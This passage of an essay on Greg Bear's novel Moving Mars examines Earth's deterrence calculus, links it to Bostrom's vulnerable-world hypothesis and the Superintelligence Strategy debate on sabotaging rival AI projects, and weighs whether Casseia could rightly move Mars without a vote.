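| Earth has tweaking | 25 | 50% | 50 | Attack |

After the Phobos warning, Earth knows that Mars can hit back, so it expects more damage from a war. It has also seen what Mars could do unprovoked, which raises its estimate of the chance of ruin. In the table, the damage from war rises by 40 and the expected loss from ruin by only 20, so Earth backs off. If the warning had raised the chance of ruin to 70 per cent, Earth would have attacked at once. Bringing Phobos home probably helped to limit the fear.

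The warning also loses its force once Earth can tweak. Earth can then hope to destroy the Olympians before they respond, so war becomes less dangerous for Earth again while the fear remains. The warning gave Mars time, which helped only if Mars used it to change the underlying situation.

The calculation assumes that an attack would certainly remove the danger. If it had only a 40 per cent chance of doing so, Earth should multiply the expected loss by 0.4 before comparing it with the cost. It would then compare 12 with a cost of 20 after the antimatter test, and 20 with a cost of 25 in the last row, and would hold back both times. A hidden second team would matter so much because it would lower the attack's chance of success, even if Earth didn't trust Mars at all.

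### Bostrom and *Superintelligence Strategy*

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, and asks what happens if we draw a black one, a technology that destroys civilisation by default. One vulnerability he discusses, "safe first strike", arises when a technology lets powerful states do enormous damage and gives them a reason to do it. Tweaking fits this description well. Bostrom's remedy is much stronger global governance. For Martians, that would mean an authority over both planets, which most of them would expect Earth to run.

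In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply similar reasoning to AI. They expect that if one state tries to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing data centres. They think the threat of this could deter such attempts, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Earth's use of the evolvons, a rough fictional equivalent, failed to stop the Olympians and united the Martians against Earth. But data centres are large and hard to hide, whereas the Olympians are a small group who can leave the solar system.

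In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected that states may not be able to see how close a rival has come, so they could miss a breakthrough or attack over a false alarm. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not need perfect observation and that states have considerable means of watching one another's projects. Their reply is reasonable for projects that need huge buildings and many staff. It would be less convincing if a few people could make the decisive advance with little equipment, as they do on Mars.

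### Whether distance protects Mars

Whether Casseia had the right to move Mars is a separate question from whether the move would protect it. The move would obviously protect Mars from missiles. But if Earth can also change the descriptor for position, the distance itself offers no protection, because Earth could send a weapon to Mars as easily as to the Moon.

Mars is safer only because Earth doesn't know where it has gone. Light from its new home will take 10,000 years to reach Earth, so telescopes won't help. Earth would have to search by ship, and there are billions of stars within that distance. One ship checking a star every minute would need about 1,900 years to check a billion, but a thousand ships would need less than two. Earth could also learn the location from a spy or a captured record. It might even be able to find Mars by its other descriptors through the Bell Continuum, which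 the published accounts don't rule out.

Mars, meanwhile, knows where Earth is. The Olympians never set up a second team, but Mars itself now serves as one, because while it is hidden it can strike Earth and Earth can't strike back. Earth has more reason than ever to fear Mars, but little chance of destroying it first until its search succeeds.

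## Who may decide for a whole planet

Casseia orders the Olympians to move Mars while Earth is attacking it, without letting the elected representatives vote. She may have judged the danger correctly and still had no right to decide for five million people. Martians had also spent years trying to make sure that nobody on Mars would ever hold that much power.

### How the decision reached her

The clans resisted a central government for as long as they could, then accepted a loose federation. Pressure from Earth did much to bring it about. In a passage that Switzer quotes, a Martian envoy admits that Mars is weak and says it can stay free only by putting its own affairs in order and conceding enough to delay the next confrontation, "perhaps a decade". Martians who accepted unity for such reasons weren't agreeing to let a president decide which sun their planet would orbit.

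Casseia's claim to office is somewhat weak. Kirkus Reviews writes that she "is elected Vice President", but *Book Review: Moving Mars* (2007), on the blog *Dougintology*, says she serves only until Mars can hold elections. Each may be right about a different time, since Anderson mentions elected representatives by the time of the move. At most, voters chose her as vice president. She becomes president because Earth's attack kills her predecessor, Ti Sandra.

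The Martian leaders kept the new physics secret and held it back as a last resort. This showed restraint, but it also meant that a handful of people would decide when it was needed.

### Economic pressure, knowledge and emergency authority

For much of the novel, Earth's power over Mars is economic. Mars needs Earth's thinkers, so Earth can hurt the Martian economy if Mars disobeys. Martians can at least see this pressure and refuse to give in, if they accept the economic harm.

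The Olympians have power because they know something nobody else on Mars does. A vote can't transfer that knowledge, and the representatives could hardly check what the physicists told them about the risks. The Olympians could also force the government to act. The published accounts don't say whether anybody approved the antimatter test that provoked Earth.

Casseia has the emergency authority of the state, but it matters only if people obey her. Only the Olympians can move Mars, and they could do it without her, yet they wait for her order. This gives Mars a crude safeguard, because either she or they can refuse to go ahead. The safeguard is weak in practice, and Mars needed a second opinion from someone less involved than Casseia and Charles. The plan is his, she depends on him to tell her what the alternatives are, and the two are former lovers who nearly died together on Phobos.

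### Her case, premise by premise

Casseia's defence needs four premises:

1. Earth is about to destroy Mars.
2. Nothing short of leaving will prevent it.
3. There is no time to consult anyone.
4. She lawfully holds the office that decides in an emergency.

Summaries of the novel describe the danger differently. Anderson writes that the Martians must leave to avoid "mutual destruction", whereas Kirkus Reviews describes a struggle that must end in either Mars's subjugation or its departure. The difference matters because a conquered people is still alive and may win its freedom back. Five million Martians could reasonably disagree about whether conquest is worse than permanent exile. If Earth meant to kill them all, far fewer would want to stay. Casseia had good reason to assume the worst during an attack that had just killed her president, but she couldn't be sure.

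Surrender was the obvious less drastic alternative to moving Mars, and the published accounts don't mention Casseia offering it at the end. It might not have worked, because Earth was afraid of what the Olympians knew, and they would still have known it after signing a treaty. Earth would have wanted to imprison or kill them.

A temporary move looks more promising. The Olympians had already brought Phobos back from Earth orbit and from another planetary system, so leaving did not have to be permanent. Casseia could have taken Mars out of reach, let the representatives debate, and returned if they voted to. But the first move left Charles in no state to make a second. couchtomoon also mentions that changed tidal forces in the mantle later lead to catastrophe, which suggests that moving a planet can also damage it. The decision may therefore have been irreversible mainly because it depended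 on one man's mind, and Casseia knew after the Phobos voyage how much strain the link put on him.

The claim that there was no time is true of the day itself but much less convincing about the period before. The government had sent Casseia to another planetary system to find out whether Mars could go there, so it was considering the move before the final assault began. The representatives could have voted in advance on the conditions for a move, even if the destination stayed secret. For instance, they might have allowed the president to move Mars if Earth attacked its cities and two other named officials agreed.

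There is a reasonable argument for keeping even that debate quiet, since Earth would have had a reason to attack sooner if it had learned that Mars was about to move out of reach. A closed session of a small committee would have reduced this risk without leaving everything to the president. Once Phobos had appeared in Earth's sky, Earth knew that the technique existed, so continued secrecy mostly kept the plan from Martians. But the *Library Journal* review on Macmillan's page says that the leaders were frantically seeking their constituents' support when Earth's theft of the technology cornered them. It isn't clear how much they told those constituents, who would have needed to know about the plan to support it.

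Earlier notice would also have helped the people who lost the vote. According to Speculiction, the journey between the two planets takes eight months. With that much warning, some Martians who had family on Earth or didn't want to live under another star could have left, but Casseia's order gave them no such choice.

Casseia's lawful office is the weakest part of the defence. Emergency powers are easiest to justify when somebody can undo their effects. In the spring of 1861, at the start of the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army without waiting for Congress, trusting it to approve afterwards. Congress did approve, but it could have refused and sent the soldiers home. The Martian representatives could not similarly reverse Casseia's decision. It is also hard to believe that clans so suspicious of central government would have given a president the power to take them out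 of the solar system for good.

An older argument does not depend on legal authority. Thomas Jefferson wrote in an 1810 letter that saving one's country is a higher duty than obeying its written laws, but that an officer who breaks the law for that reason does so at his own peril and must "throw himself on the justice of his country". This argument suits Casseia better than the claim that her office entitled her to act. It would let her give the order, provided Martians could judge her for it later.

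### Prison and honours

Martians blame Casseia for stranding them far from everything they know, and they imprison her and the Olympians for a time. couchtomoon also mentions a violent coup on Mars but doesn't say when it happens. If the coup came after the move, the people who jailed Casseia may have had less right to speak for Mars than she did.

The Martians' survival is a poor test of Casseia's decision, though her defenders can cite it against those who complained. If the temptation to try every truth had overcome Charles during the move, it might have killed everyone on Mars, and her reasons for giving the order would have been no better or worse. Her decision should be judged by the odds when she made it. Suppose that staying carried an 80 per cent chance of death for everyone and moving carried 30 per cent. Moving would then be the better bet even if it killed them all. But only Casseia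 and the Olympians had any basis for estimating the risk of moving, and the other five million people were staking their lives on that estimate without knowing.

The Martians' survival also doesn't show how they would have voted. Their anger afterwards suggests many would have voted no, but people who are safe and miss their old sky may answer differently from people under attack.

Imprisoning Casseia acknowledges that her critics have a real grievance, since they lost their sun, their trade with the rest of the Triple and any contact with relatives on Earth or the Moon without being asked. It does not imply that they would have been better off staying. The later honours are less of a vindication than they seem, because they are for the result and have no bearing on the lack of a vote.

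Some of the people who honour Casseia may also have given up very little. Her memoir opens, in the excerpt on Macmillan's page, with the words "The young may not remember Mars of old, under the yellow Sun". Martians who grew up after the move can be grateful for their freedom without missing what was lost. Casseia does remember the old Mars. At the end of the novel, years later, she looks at the new sky, still unsure, and hopes she decided correctly.

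### Bear's distrust of elites

When Bear told Means that his politics were anti-elite, he was talking about politics in general, not *Moving Mars*. He went straight on to discuss *Vitals*, a conspiracy novel in which he had set out to skewer readers on both the right and the left.

Bear also complained about groups that "seek to exclude" others, and the Olympians certainly exclude people. But they gain no advantage from it, since they go to prison and their leader is permanently damaged, so they perhaps only half fit his definition of an elite. This defence depends on their motives, however, which the Martians they took with them had no way to check.

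Casseia is harder to excuse on these grounds. She makes the decision when the crisis comes, and she belongs to a banking family that is one of the oldest and most conservative clans on Mars. Alex complained that a planet run by banks and powerful families offers little that readers haven't seen on Earth.

Bear came closer to the novel's problem in *Greg Bear*, an interview in Lightspeed's December 2010 issue. When the interviewers asked whether it was unwise to advertise humanity's presence to aliens, he called for a worldwide discussion and said that "small groups of nerds" shouldn't be making such decisions by themselves. Like moving Mars, sending a signal to the stars can't be undone, and everybody has to live with the consequences. But nobody has to send a signal by a deadline, so waiting for the discussion would do little harm. Applied to Mars, Bear's view would count more heavily against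 the secrecy before the attack than against the order Casseia gave during it.

In the same interview, Bear talked happily about his years of advising American officials on space policy and security. He seems to have been comfortable with small groups of experts advising a government, but not with their deciding for everyone. The Olympians begin as advisers, but by the end Casseia has no plan except the one they propose.

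### Could deliberation have worked?

FatPresident, who reviewed the novel on the website Worlds Without End in 2016, found it hopeful about people's ability to build just and open societies through deliberation, but despairing of their ability to stay calm or compassionate in a crisis. The hopeful half is convincing, since the Martians do agree on a constitution through discussion. The despair fits the angry crowds after the move better than the move itself. Casseia never let deliberation start when Earth attacked, so the move was not a failure of deliberation.

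The same reviewer wondered whether Bear had in mind the way small parts of the brain take over when a person is in danger. Bear had at least thought about something similar. He told Thacker, in *Tech Flesh 2*, that the conscious mind reacts after the fact to what other parts of the mind have done, and sometimes criticizes them. He also thought that living things and societies work in many of the same ways. On this model, the Martian public is like the conscious mind, judging what a smaller, faster part has already done. That describes the plot fairly well, but it would be a bad rule for governing, because the parts of a brain share one body, while some Martians lost much more than others through Casseia's order.

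couchtomoon reads the novel as a story about bad timing, in which everything might have worked out if it had happened a little later and more slowly. The lesson might be that great scientific and political changes are inevitable, but painful when someone forces them and often badly planned. Bear's comments to Thacker are more cheerful. Talking about biotechnology, he said that society absorbs change through argument, competition and even fighting, and that people change sides as they get time to adapt. The Martians who jail Casseia and later honour her follow this pattern. But calling the change inevitable lets her government off too lightly. Somebody was probably going to discover tweaking sooner or later, whereas the government chose to keep its plans from the people it would be moving.

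Speculiction is much harsher, calling the ending classic American "anti-diplomacy" that the plot has been arranged to justify. The charge of anti-diplomacy is unfair to Casseia, who had gone to Earth to negotiate and come home with nothing. But the complaint about the plot is a good one, because Casseia's first three premises get their strength from the attack Bear wrote. Real leaders also announce that destruction is near and that there is no time to ask anyone, and some of them are mistaken or lying.

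Brothers Judd suggests that how much readers enjoy the book may depend on how much they fear belonging to something larger than themselves. The review contrasts E. M. Forster's "Only connect" with Huckleberry Finn's plan to light out for the Territory, and Brothers Judd expects readers who side with Huck to like the novel. Unlike Huck, who plans to go alone, Casseia takes five million people with her, including some who would rather have stayed.
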